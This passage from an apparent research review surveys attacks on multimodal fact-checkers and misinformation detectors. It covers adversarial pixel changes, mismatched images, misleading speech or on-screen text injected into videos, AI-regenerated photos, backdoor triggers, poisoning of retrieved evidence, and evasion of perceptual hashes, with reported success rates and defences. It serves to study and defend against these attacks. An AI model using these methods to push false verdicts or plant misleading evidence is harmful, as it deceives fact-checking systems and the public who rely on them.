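Attackers control everything in their own posts, so the post is the easiest thing for them to change. To get the Norford post approved, an attacker could adjust the pixels of the Westbridge photograph, replace it with a picture that suits the caption better, add false text to it, or have an image generator redraw the flood. Researchers have tested versions of all four attacks, but mostly on misinformation detectors, which only classify a post, and on general question-answering models. Of these experiments, DriftBench is the closest to fact-checking because the detectors it tested on regenerated news posts also used evidence from the web.

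### Small changes to the pixels

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, consists of 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes each number very slightly, and every change shifts the network's output in the same direction, the total effect can be large even though the picture looks the same. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether to raise or lower each number.

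In a shared embedding, the attacker can aim at a particular caption. Let e(v) be the vector for the picture v, and w the vector for the caption. The attacker looks for a small change δ such that

cos(e(v + δ), w) > cos(e(v), w),

where no entry of δ exceeds a limit low enough that people don't notice the difference. The Westbridge photograph would then lie closer to the words "Norford city centre last week", and a checker that treats closeness as agreement would be more likely to approve the post. The same method could push a genuine photograph away from its true caption. It may achieve little against a system that looks up where the photograph came from, because an almost identical picture may still lead the search to the 2019 page.

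In 2022, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of attacks on misinformation detectors, which targeted a different kind of network. They tested five detectors that judge posts from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo by their words and picture, without retrieving evidence. All five used VGG19, an image-recognition network that anyone can download. VGG19 has no matching text encoder, so the attacks disturbed how the detectors processed the picture but did not move it towards a caption in a space shared by images and text.

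The researchers used five adversarial methods, three on pictures and two on English text. Before the attacks, all five detectors were right more than 70% of the time. Attacks on the pictures cut accuracy to about 30%, which is worse than guessing between "real" and "fake", because these attacks push each answer towards the wrong label. Attacks on the text lowered accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

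This comparison favours the image attacks. The attackers had a full copy of the image network, whereas one of the two text methods assumed no knowledge of the detector. The altered pictures also looked normal to people, while the altered text was easy to spot. The detectors were probably weaker on the image side, but the size of the gap may be due as much to differences between the attacks as to the detectors.

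Chen and colleagues also conclude that detectors do worst when an attacker changes both the picture and the text, but the rounded figures they give don't show this. They describe accuracy falling "near to 40%" in the comparison that includes the joint attack, and to about 30% for attacks on the picture alone. In one example, a detector caught a fake post after a change to the picture alone or the text alone, but missed it after both changes.

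When Chen and colleagues resized the altered pictures before testing them, the detectors regained more than 30 points of accuracy. Many websites resize uploaded pictures, so some of these attacks might fail even without a deliberate defence, although an attacker who expected resizing might be able to allow for it. The oldest of the five detectors was slightly less accurate than the others on unaltered posts but more robust to attack, which the researchers attribute to the way it relates the picture to the words.

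The two backdoor methods assume that a dishonest developer has altered the training data. When half the training texts contained a hidden trigger, one detector's accuracy fell to 63.70%. Image triggers did more damage in pictures of widely discussed events. When a tenth of the training examples had triggers, a defence that finds and removes suspicious examples restored accuracy to 88.43%, almost the same as the clean model's.

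Detectors may be weak on the image side partly because they rely heavily on pictures. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, built 675 detectors from different combinations of parts and removed one modality at a time. Their main measure was macro-precision, which is how often a label is right when the detector gives it, averaged over the labels. Removing the picture lowered it by 13.42 points on average, compared with 4.83 for removing the text.

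Part of this gap may arise because the text encoders received at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the articles in one of the three datasets average well over 1,000 words. Removing the text from that dataset lowered performance by only 1.39 points, perhaps because the detectors had received so little of it. Sharma and Patil tested no attacks, and a detector that relies on pictures isn't necessarily easy to fool by altering them.

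They also found that the best image encoders were SigLIP and CLIP, both trained to match pictures with text. This gives developers a good reason to use shared embeddings, which the 2022 test did not attack. As described earlier, researchers have attacked general vision-language models by altering pictures to shift their embeddings, but the success of those attacks doesn't show how often similar ones would change a fact-checker's verdict.

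### Pictures that do not match the words

An attacker can also pair an unaltered picture with unaltered text that doesn't belong with it. A well-chosen picture may seem to confirm a false caption, as in the Norford post, or an unsuitable one may make a checker reject a true report.

*VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) tested mismatches alongside changes to each modality. Its dataset has 31,339 news articles, each with a picture. Models had to classify whether an article was likely to contain disinformation, without outside evidence. The text changes were synonyms, misspellings and negations, and the picture changes were blur, noise and resizing. Unlike the pixel changes above, blur and noise are not tailored to a particular model, so they test general robustness more than resistance to a skilled attacker.

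These are the drops in F1 for the eight vision-language models, with averages calculated from the published figures:

| Change | Range (points) | Average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.9–2.8 | 2.3 |
| Picture only | 2.7–3.4 | 3.0 |
| Picture and text mismatched | 5.4–7.0 | 6.2 |
| Text and picture both altered | 9.8–12.6 | 11.1 |

Altering both the text and the picture reduced performance by about twice the sum of the drops from altering each alone. This would make sense if a model can use an intact picture to make up for damaged text, and vice versa, but can't compensate when both are damaged.

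That explanation and the table itself are both open to doubt. Raza and colleagues list the same kinds of drop for seven language-only models, which they evaluated on text alone. Blurring a picture shouldn't affect a model that never receives it, yet these models lost between 1.8 and 3.2 points. The dataset includes written descriptions of the pictures, so the models may have received altered descriptions instead. The rows for InternLM2-7B and InternVL2-8B are also identical, probably because of a copying error.

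The largest reported drop is also unclear. It is for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, fine-tuned on the dataset, when both modalities are altered. The text gives a decrease of 26.4%, but the table gives a fall of 22.36 points, to 53.54% accuracy. That fall is measured from 75.90%, the unattacked accuracy of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The table has no unattacked figure for the 11B model, so neither number can be confirmed. The 53.54% is poor in any case, because 57.1% of the articles in the whole dataset are labelled "likely", and a program that always gave that answer would do slightly better.

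The alterations may also have changed the correct answers. Negating a sentence in a true article introduces a false claim, and pairing an article with the wrong picture can mislead readers even if every sentence is true. Raza and colleagues report that negations and mismatches in particular led models to answer "disinformation". Under the success condition given earlier, some of those answers would be correct, and the drop in F1 would partly measure how well the models detected the change.

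Random mismatches are also easier to notice than the ones a deceiver would choose, the same problem as with NewsCLIPpings. In 2022, Chen and colleagues created more realistic mismatches by swapping pictures between real and fake posts about the same event. When fake text appeared with a picture from a real post, accuracy on the fake posts fell to 6.44%. Swapping the text instead made little difference. If the falsehood was in the text, the drop in accuracy is a very serious failure, because the attacker needed only another photograph of the event. But if the picture was the fake part, replacing it may have made the post true.

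### Words in the picture or the soundtrack

Vision-language models can read text in pictures, and some newer models also process speech. This is useful for checking posts, but it also lets anyone who edits a picture or clip supply words to the model. The altered shop sign described earlier is one example. In a video, a voice-over could also name Norford, or claim that independent sources have confirmed the footage.

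Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, measured how often such words change a model's answers about a video. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and added speech or on-screen text that supported it. The attack requires editing the video but not access to the model. The study tests question answering, not fact-checking, and the models could not look anything up. The researchers first released it in April 2026 and later added newer models.

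Their attack success rate is the share of all answers that match the attacker's choice, including answers that would have matched without the attack. The first column below therefore gives the rate for unaltered videos. The results are from WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound:

| Model | Unaltered (%) | Misleading speech (%) | Misleading on-screen text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
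| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.67 | 60.57 | 73.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.58 | 48.33 | 49.82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.53 | 43.41 | 56.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.03 | 32.18 | 41.01 |

Misleading speech lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent model, from 69.27% to 37.22%, so the model must have failed at least 46% of the questions it had answered correctly before. Misleading words in the written prompt steered it 53.82% of the time, slightly less often than the same words on the screen.

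The models failed because of the meaning of the words, not because the soundtrack was disturbed. Random noise and unrelated speech hardly changed the answers of the two models tested with them. Speech that supported a wrong answer changed many answers, and it changed more when another language model had written it. All of these sounds had little effect on PandaGPT, an older model that handles speech poorly. Models that understand speech better may therefore be more vulnerable to this attack, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was more robust than the weaker models in the table.

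#### Speech and on-screen text together

On a second dataset, MMA-Bench, some questions are about what is visible and others about what is audible. This lets the researchers see whether words in one modality affect answers about the other, and what happens if speech and on-screen text support the same wrong answer:

| Model and type of question | Speech only (%) | On-screen text only (%) | Both, same wrong answer (%) |
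|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, visual | 24.27 | 50.34 | 83.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 34.93 | 46.17 | 83.43 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, visual | 0.76 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, audio | 6.69 | 12.21 | 17.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, visual | 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, audio | 1.67 | 2.60 | 5.65 |

Speech changed nearly a quarter of Qwen's answers about what was visible in the untouched frames, which fits the definition of a cross-modal attack. Combining speech and text made the attack much stronger on Qwen. The combination also strengthened the attack on the two Gemini models for audio questions, but not for visual ones.

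Qwen's accuracy on visual questions fell by 60.25 points when the speech and the text supported the same wrong answer, and by 56.12 points when they supported different ones. In the second case, its wrong answers were split between those two answers. An attacker who only wants to prevent a correct verdict may not need the modalities to agree, but one who wants a particular verdict does better if they do.

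The Gemini models were far more robust on MMA-Bench than on WorldSense. One likely reason is that the speech on WorldSense repeated the wording of an answer option, whereas on MMA-Bench it only named an object. The high attack success rates on WorldSense therefore apply to an attacker who knows the question and the options. Someone attacking a fact-checker would have similar knowledge, since the question is usually whether the claim is true and there are only a few possible verdicts.

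#### From question answering to fact-checking

The test in the study that comes closest to a fact-checking verdict is a content-moderation task, in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had to decide whether videos were harmful. Adding speech that said the videos were safe reduced the share of harmful videos it flagged from 26.16% to 8.04%. The model performed poorly even before the attack. The speech also made it less likely to flag harmless videos, so the attack made the model more likely to call any video safe, rather than concealing harmful content specifically.

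Viewers would notice most of the stronger attacks. Sixteen people listened to the altered clips at different volumes. At one very low volume, the added voice went unnoticed in 77.3% of ratings, but the success rate on Qwen rose only from 18.3% to 21.9%. The success rate reached 54.7% at a volume where listeners noticed the voice every time. But an attacker doesn't always need to hide the false words, because many ordinary videos have narration and captions, and the added words can seem like part of the original.

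Telling the model to ignore instructions in the video reduced the attack's success rate on WorldSense only from 60.57% to 58.80%. Further training on clips with misleading speech lowered it to 51.99%, which is still much too high for a fact-checker to rely on the model.

A fact-checker that searches for evidence could find the original video and detect that the voice-over or sign was added, a defence these models lacked. A system that works from a transcript may be worse off, for the reasons given earlier. This study provides no direct evidence for either possibility.

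### Regenerated pictures

An attacker with no access to the checker can use an image generator to make a new picture with the same general content as an old one. The new picture may show another flooded street with shopfronts and people wading, but none of its pixels come from the Westbridge photograph. A reverse image search for it may miss the 2019 page, and the vision-language model may interpret the new scene differently.

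Chen and colleagues ran a small, early version of this test in 2022 by turning the people pictured in fake Twitter posts into cartoons. One detector's accuracy on the altered posts was 36.30%. The cartoons were only 64 pixels wide, so lost detail may have caused some of the failures.

DriftBench is a much larger test. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, began with 2,000 true image-text pairs and 2,000 false ones from NewsCLIPpings. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite text and the FLUX.1 image generators to make new pictures. The finished set has 16,000 items in eight groups of 2,000:

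| Group | Picture | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original true news | Original | Original | Real |
| True news, new picture | Regenerated | Original | Real |
| True news, reworded | Original | Reworded | Real |
| True news, both changed | Regenerated | Reworded | Real |
| Original false pair | Original, from another story | Original | Fake |
| False pair, new picture | Regenerated | Original | Fake |
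| Invented text | Original | Invented | Fake |
| Invented news | Invented | Invented | Fake |

For each item, Li and colleagues collected the titles of web pages where the picture appeared and the results of a text search. They tested six detectors. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-VL-Plus are general models, which received the post with the page titles. SNIFFER, CMIE and LEMMA are specialised systems that use web evidence to detect multimodal misinformation. DriftBench and CMIE share some authors. The general models date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may give different results.

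#### What regeneration did

Replacing the original pictures with regenerated ones lowered average F1 by 14.8 points. That headline figure covers this one change, not all the variations in the dataset. The table gives the results before and after:

| Detector | Overall accuracy (%) | True news labelled real (%) | False pairs labelled fake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 → 64.4 | 75.6 → 35.7 | 91.1 → 93.1 |
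| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 → 72.4 | 89.2 → 53.5 | 87.5 → 91.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7 → 63.7 | 91.1 → 62.7 | 56.3 → 64.7 |
| CMIE | 90.9 → 72.4 | 93.6 → 72.8 | 88.2 → 72.1 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 → 73.5 | 93.2 → 76.0 | 76.2 → 71.1 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 → 68.9 | 92.8 → 83.1 | 66.5 → 54.7 |

After regeneration, the general models caught slightly more of the false pairs and lost accuracy only because they rejected more true news. All three specialised systems missed more false pairs. Regenerating the Westbridge photograph would therefore probably not help an attacker get the Norford post past Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it could help against the specialised systems.

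A missing match can change the model's answer, as it did for a true report that a 27-year-old, known for his partying, was returning to Afghanistan. With the original photograph, the web evidence identified Prince Harry, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the post. The regenerated picture still showed a soldier and a military helicopter, but it did not lead to Harry's name. The model then found no connection between the picture and the text, and called the post misinformation.

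Rewording had little effect. Among true news items with their original pictures, the share that each detector labelled real changed by between −5.5 and +0.2 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share fell the most, from 89.2% to 83.7%. GPT-4o was asked to reword the items while preserving their meaning, not to find wording that would fool a detector, so this result doesn't contradict the much larger effects of the text attacks described earlier.

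The specialised detectors missed most of what appear to be the fully invented items. CMIE labelled 23.1% of them fake, LEMMA 25.5% and SNIFFER 17.9%, compared with 75.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The appendix calls this group regenerated and reworded, but the dataset has no such group for false news, so the name seems to be a mistake.) The specialised detectors look for disagreement between a picture and its caption, which is absent when the picture was generated from an invented caption.

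#### When "fake" may be the right answer

DriftBench labels a true report "real" even after a generator has replaced its photograph, on the grounds that the news is still true. Three graduate students compared a sample of 160 items with the originals, and Li and colleagues report that 98.6% of the altered true items kept their core meaning.

But a news caption often describes what a photograph shows, as well as what happened. One item in the dataset describes volunteers fighting a bushfire at Winmalee, Australia, on Wednesday. A generated picture can show volunteers fighting a bushfire, but not those volunteers on that Wednesday. If the post presents the picture as a photograph of the event, a checker may be right to label it fake. The students judged whether the meaning had survived, which doesn't establish whether the picture was presented honestly.

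After regeneration, GPT-4o-mini labelled 64.3% of the true reports fake. DriftBench counts all of these answers as errors. Under a convention that treats any post with a fabricated photograph as false, they would all be correct, and GPT-4o-mini would go from the worst score on these items to the best.

That wouldn't make it a good detector of generated pictures. Its verdict in the Prince Harry example would be correct under the stricter convention, but it rejected the post because the picture and the text seemed unrelated, and gave no sign of having detected that the picture was generated.

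The results for false pairs are safer to rely on, because a mismatched post is still false after someone regenerates the picture. CMIE's accuracy on these pairs fell from 88.2% to 72.1%, LEMMA's from 66.5% to 54.7% and SNIFFER's from 76.2% to 71.1%. These declines are the best evidence in DriftBench that regeneration can help a false post escape detection, though they are much smaller than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fall of 35.7 points on true news.

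#### Adding false evidence to a regenerated post

Li and colleagues also tested what happened when the evidence was false. GPT-4o wrote statements that wrongly supported or refuted each post, and the researchers inserted them among the five items of evidence they had retrieved. All of these posts already had regenerated pictures, so the accuracies below show the additional effect of the planted evidence:

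| Detector | Regenerated picture (%) | With planted evidence added (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4 | 44.6 | −19.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4 | 66.7 | −5.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 63.7 | 37.2 | −26.5 |
| CMIE | 72.4 | 66.8 | −5.6 |
| SNIFFER | 73.5 | 70.3 | −3.2 |
| LEMMA | 68.9 | 41.9 | −27.0 |

These figures come from the appendix of the 2025 preprint. The preprint's main table on planted evidence repeats the accuracies from the regeneration test, apparently by mistake. The version that Li and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the corrected numbers.

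LEMMA, a specialised system, lost more accuracy under planted evidence than any other detector, although both versions state that specialised systems such as CMIE and LEMMA are more stable than general models. The claim is true of CMIE, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, lost about as little accuracy. The losses varied more within each group than between the groups, so whether a system is specialised is a poor guide to its stability.

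After the false evidence was added, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-VL-Plus and LEMMA all scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini labelled only 3.3% of the true reports real, down from 35.7%. The labelling problem applies to those reports too, but false pairs were also missed more often. LEMMA caught 40.7% of them, down from 54.7%.

In one of these failures, the planted statement was not clearly false in itself. The post paired a caption about the racehorse trainer Nicky Henderson and his Cheltenham Gold Cup winner with a picture of a different horse. The planted statement largely repeated the caption, which was presumably true of its own story. But it was listed as the title of a page where the picture had supposedly appeared, which implied that the picture showed Henderson's horse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had previously rejected the post, but now accepted it because the title matched the text.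 This cross-modal failure took only one line of text, but the researchers put that line straight into the evidence list, whereas an attacker would first have to get a search to return it.

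## Attacks that plant false evidence

An attacker who leaves the Norford post alone can still change what a checker finds when it looks into the post.

### Retrieval and persuasion

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, set out two conditions for planted evidence. Let q be what the system searches for, p a planted item and d a genuine item in the database. The item p meets the retrieval condition if

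sim(q, p) > sim(q, d) for every d,

where sim is a similarity score such as the cosine. It meets the second condition, which for a fact-checker amounts to persuasion, if the model gives the attacker's answer when p is the only evidence it reads.

Neither condition is quite what an attacker needs. A system that reads three results will also read a planted item that ranks third, so the item doesn't have to beat every genuine one. And an item that persuades a model by itself may fail when a genuine page beside it contradicts it. For practical purposes, the chance of success is

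P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(wrong verdict | retrieved).

If a search returns the planted page for 80% of claims and the page changes the verdict on half of those, the attack succeeds on 40% of all claims.

Making a planted passage rank well in search can make it less likely to change the verdict. Qazi and colleagues point out that some earlier attacks on text search produced passages that ranked well but made no sense, and such passages may have little effect on a verdict model. Their false sentences were fluent and supported a particular wrong label. On one dataset, these sentences made up 7.4% of the collection but up to 35.2% of what the search returned for the training claims.

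A post's picture can give an attacker a second way to get false evidence retrieved. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) describes a checker that uses the post's picture to search for text and the post's text to search for pictures. An attacker's page that ranks too low in the text search might still appear in the image search if it contains a copy of the post's photograph.

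A picture can also persuade readers by appearing to show what text can only state. For example, a false article might say that a flood was in Norford, and a photograph with an altered street sign would appear to show it there. Software that checks only the article's text would not detect the altered sign.

### Three attacks on question answering

The most detailed experiments test attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve pictures and text from a database and use them to answer questions. None of the systems tested is a fact-checker. Besides Poisoned-MRAG, the main studies are *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) and *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

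The table covers attackers with no access to the search model or the answering model. Success means that the system gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen, and the ranges cover the different models and settings:

| Attack and question set | Planted for each question | Database | Items the model reads | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PoisonRAG, MultimodalQA | One generated picture with a false caption | The questions' own pictures and captions | 1 | 22.4–46.4 |
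| MM-PoisonRAG, WebQA | One generated picture with a false caption | The questions' own pictures and captions | 2 | 15.3–20.2 |
| Poisoned-MRAG, InfoSeek | Five copies of the question's picture with false text | 481,782 image-text pairs | 3 | 96–100 |
| Poisoned-MRAG, OVEN | Five copies of the question's picture with false text | 335,135 image-text pairs | 3 | 92–96 |
| Vis-Poison, WebQA | One edited picture and no text | 30,000 general photographs | 1 | 40.2–65.4 |

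The differences in success have a lot to do with how much the attacker planted and how much genuine evidence the model read.

#### MM-PoisonRAG

Ha and colleagues used two older open models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, and kept only questions that neither could answer without evidence. They don't state the size of the databases, but the way they built them suggests a few hundred items for MultimodalQA and a few thousand for WebQA, both very small compared with the web.

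Ha and colleagues also tested an attacker who has a full copy of CLIP, the search model, and can adjust the planted picture to suit the question. Success on MultimodalQA then reached 56.8%. On WebQA, the system retrieved the planted pair up to 99.8% of the time but gave the attacker's answer at most 23.0% of the time. They attributed the lower figure to the genuine item, which the model could read alongside the false one.

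Another of their tests shows that the system can retrieve planted evidence without giving the attacker's answer. They kept the false captions but changed the pictures. With a blank picture, the system never retrieved the planted pair and gave the attacker's answer for 4.8% of questions. With the question's original picture, it retrieved the pair for 43.2% of questions but still gave the attacker's answer for only 4.8%, presumably because the original picture still showed the right answer.

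Ha and colleagues conclude that false text alone is not enough, but that may not hold for a miscaptioned photograph. A model can detect the colour of a dress from the image, whatever the caption says. The Westbridge photograph, however, may contain nothing that shows it dates from 2019, so a false date in the caption might go uncontradicted.

Another attack used a single picture meant to come up in every search and disrupt the answer to every question. When the attacker had full access to all the models, accuracy fell to as little as 1.6% on MultimodalQA and to zero on WebQA. But accuracy on MultimodalQA fell by less than five points when one model ranked the evidence and a different one answered. Anyone running a fact-checker would also quickly notice if it failed on every claim.

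The defences did little to stop the attacks. Rewording the question left the attacks about as effective as before. Using CLIP to compare each picture with its caption caught none of the planted pairs, probably because the attackers had made the two match. The best detector combined signals from the text and the picture. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 5% of genuine pairs, it caught 10.4% of the pairs planted by attackers who had no access to the search model.

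#### Poisoned-MRAG

Each question in this study pairs a picture with text, much like a post. In one example, the picture shows the White House, the text asks which building it is, and the attacker wants the answer "Buckingham Palace". To get that answer, the attacker plants copies of the picture with false text, which is similar to publishing pages that repeat the Westbridge photograph with the Norford caption.

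Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested 50 questions from each of two databases, InfoSeek and OVEN, on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old by 2026. The attack succeeded on average 98% of the time on InfoSeek and 94% on OVEN. However, the attacker planted five pairs and the model read only three, so all the evidence it saw was planted.

One of the defences gives a fairer idea of how persuasive a single planted pair is. It deleted duplicate pictures, which left one false pair among the three that the model read. Success fell to 54% on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN. A single false pair therefore still prevailed in more than half the cases, even with two genuine items beside it. (The filter recognises only identical files, and copies of a photograph on the web often differ in size or compression.)

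A second version of the attack requires a full copy of the search model. The attacker generates new pictures that fit the false text, then adjusts their pixels so that the search still finds them. Its success rate averaged 90% on InfoSeek and 86% on OVEN. Deleting duplicates had no effect, but rewording the question cut success on InfoSeek from 94% to 74% in a test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software that removes pixel changes from pictures cut success on OVEN by 66 points, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70% and took about 23 hours on four powerful graphics processors.

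Searching by picture and by text separately, then pooling the results, was the most relevant defence for fact-checkers because many checkers already work this way. In a test on 20 InfoSeek questions, it reduced the copied pictures' success rate from 100% to 85%. It also reduced accuracy without an attack from 95% to 60%, a large loss for the protection it gave.

#### Vis-Poison

The most recent of the three studies uses six answering models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The attacker edits a detail in a genuine picture but does not control any text. Suppose the attacker alters a rooster's foot in a picture, and a user asks how many toes a rooster has. An automatic caption would probably mention the rooster but not its toes, so the search could find the picture, and checking the caption would reveal nothing false. Because the question is about toes, the answering model would then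 focus on the altered foot.

In searches of 30,000 photographs, the edited picture ranked first between 57.2% and 88.0% of the time. Once a model had the picture, it gave the attacker's answer in about 70% of cases. The reported end-to-end success rate was 40.16% to 65.40%, close to the roughly 40% to 62% obtained by multiplying these figures. Even when a model could answer correctly without any evidence, the false picture changed its answer 62.4% of the time. Altering signs, as in the Norford example, worked in 78.6% of cases, while changing the layout of a scene worked in 53.9%.

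The test favours the attacker in several ways. The databases held everyday photographs with no particular connection to the questions, and Liang and colleagues don't mention adding the unedited originals, so the planted picture had little relevant competition. The model also read only one picture. The success rates leave out edits that failed to show the intended wrong answer. Only 4,416 of 6,046 attempts succeeded in showing it, so counting the rest as failures would lower the range to roughly 29% to 48%. An attacker can discard a bad edit before publishing it, but the lower range is a better guide to how many questions they could target.

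A forensic detector flagged only 3.89% of the edited pictures, and a check of their captions blocked 22.78%. Giving the models three pictures instead of one reduced the attack's success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%. The two extra pictures came from the same general collection, so this test doesn't show what would happen if one contradicted the planted picture.

### From question answering to fact-checking

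To infer that these attacks would work on fact-checkers, we have to assume that fact-checkers also retrieve by similarity, read what they retrieve, and can be misled by false evidence.

Some fact-checkers do retrieve evidence by similarity, as the attacks assume. Ullrich and Drchal's system searches stored text this way, and the AVerImaTeC baseline does the same with images. DEFAME, however, can search the live web. An attacker would then need a search engine to index the false page and rank it near the top, and search engines don't rank by similarity alone. None of the three studies tested whether an attacker could achieve this.

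Fact-checkers also write their own queries, and splitting a claim into sub-questions makes those queries harder to predict. This is an obstacle for all three attacks, which fit the planted evidence to a known question. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the question put to a medical system, and say such attacks weaken substantially without that knowledge. The assumption is more realistic for fact-checking, since someone who writes a post knows which photograph the checker will search for. They won't know the text queries, although Fact2Fiction showed that an attacker can guess sub-questions well enough.

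Vis-Poison works only if the retrieved picture itself reaches the model that gives the verdict. DEFAME downloads pictures from the pages it finds, but it also summarises the results and discards what seems unhelpful. A checker that keeps only the text of a page would not receive the altered detail, though a false caption could still mislead it.

Two papers show directly that false evidence can mislead a fact-checker. Fact2Fiction reversed verdicts with planted text, and DriftBench's planted statements lowered the accuracy of misinformation detectors that use web evidence. It remains uncertain how much weighing sources and comparing several pages protects a checker.

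Weighing sources is an old idea. The checker in *Fact-Checking Meets Fauxtography* (2019) took up to 50 pages from a reverse image search and used the shares from sites rated high, mixed and low for factuality as a signal. But an attacker's new website will probably have no rating. Over 40% of the pages that Papadopoulos and colleagues retrieved had none either. A checker that ignores unrated sites would avoid many planted pages, but it would also miss a lot of honest local reporting.

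The WebQA results suggest that comparing several pages helps when the attacker has planted only one, but it may not help when they have planted many. With ten planted pairs per question, Poisoned-MRAG's success rate stayed close to 100% however many results the model read, within the range tested. On the dataset where Qazi and colleagues found the most damage, retrieving more sentences increased the damage. With one search model, the loss in F1 grew from 11.9% with three sentences to 39.0% with ten. Those figures come from single runs, and the false sentences were in the training evidence, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of planting evidence for a live search.

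The inference is therefore fairly strong for a checker that searches a stored collection and passes pictures to a vision-language model, provided the attacker can add to the collection. It is much weaker for a checker that searches the live web. The success rates do not carry over to either kind of checker. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) analyzes DEFAME using a list of risks that includes evidence poisoning, but it does not test an attack.

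### Interfering with reverse image search

A checker would normally use reverse image search to discover that the Norford photograph came from Westbridge. An attacker could stop the search from finding the 2019 page, or surround that page with others that repeat the false caption.

#### Hiding the original

To hide the original, an attacker must change the photograph enough that a search no longer matches it with earlier copies. The closest research is on perceptual hashes, short codes designed to stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or compressed. Platforms use them to recognise known illegal images, for example.

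Researchers disagree about how easy these hashes are to evade. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) concluded that current hashes were not robust, even against an attacker with no inside knowledge, and that there was no straightforward fix. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) found that three widely used hashes, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, were significantly robust. Both studies included PDQ, so the choice of hash can't fully explain the disagreement.

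*Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes making an invisible change to a picture before publication so that later copies are harder to disguise. It reports fewer successful attacks across eight hashes based on neural networks. A newspaper could protect its future photographs this way, but not the copies of the 2019 picture already online.

All three studies test whether software can match two versions of a picture, but none tests a fact-checking pipeline, and a commercial search engine may not use any of these hashes. The results therefore don't show how often a disguised photograph would change a verdict.

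A search can easily miss the original even without an attack, as Google Lens did for about three-quarters of the videos in Yu and colleagues' test. Dufour and colleagues found that published fact checks that mention a reverse image search almost always report a successful one. It seems more likely that fact-checkers don't write about failed searches than that the searches nearly always work.

When image search fails, a fact-checker can still search by text. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) describes a photograph of a military convoy in dry, mountainous country. The researchers guessed from the landscape that it showed the war in Tigray, searched for a few descriptive words, and found the captioned original as the tenth result. A system that reads only the top three results would have missed it. Similarly, if an attacker hid the Westbridge photograph from image search, a checker that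 recognised the street might still find it.

#### Surrounding the picture with false pages

An attacker can plant false evidence about a photograph without altering it. If enough websites publish the photograph with the Norford caption, they may push the 2019 page out of the results the checker reads. DEFAME takes up to three pages from each search, so a few high-ranking copies could be enough. Poisoned-MRAG had the same advantage, with five planted pairs competing for three places.

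Ordinary reposting already has a similar effect. *From Verification to Amplification* (2026) reports an audit of Google's reverse image search that collected 34,486 top-ranked results for newly identified misleading images over 15 days. Less than 30% of the results debunked the image, and many were irrelevant or repeated the misinformation. The audit didn't test an automated checker, but one that used those results would have had the same mixture to work with.

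The closest example of this failure in a deployed system comes from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. For *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, its staff used Google Lens to search screenshots from misleading videos they had already checked. For at least ten clips, the AI-written summaries failed to recognise inauthentic content or made false claims about it. In four cases, they repeated the claims that had circulated with the clips, although Full Fact had published corrections. The summaries also changed when staff repeated a search. Full Fact chose the clips itself and doesn't attribute the errors to planted pages, so the examples don't establish a failure rate or show that an attack occurred.

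How well surrounding works depends on how the checker uses the pages. A checker that counts agreement would accept twenty copies of the Norford caption over one old report, while one that looks for the earliest reliable copy needs only the 2019 page, provided the search returns it. But an attacker can exploit a checker that relies on dates by publishing a genuine photograph of last week's flood on a page with a false 2019 date. The checker may then decide that the photograph is old and reject a true post.

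## Whether a second modality protects a fact-checker

Tracing a post's photograph as well as checking its caption could make a fact-checker harder or easier to fool. To get the Norford post approved, an attacker might have to fool both the text search and the image search, since either one could expose the post. But the image search also gives the attacker something else to tamper with. Which effect matters more depends on how the system combines its findings and on whether the two searches tend to fail on the same posts.

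### Two obstacles or two openings

A second modality should protect a fact-checker if an attacker must deceive both modalities, the two fail independently, and the system notices when they conflict. But it could also make the system more vulnerable, because it gives attackers another input to manipulate, and one convincing falsehood can be enough to decide the verdict. DEFAME showed how this could happen when it judged prematurely, sometimes approving a post as soon as it found any picture that matched the words.

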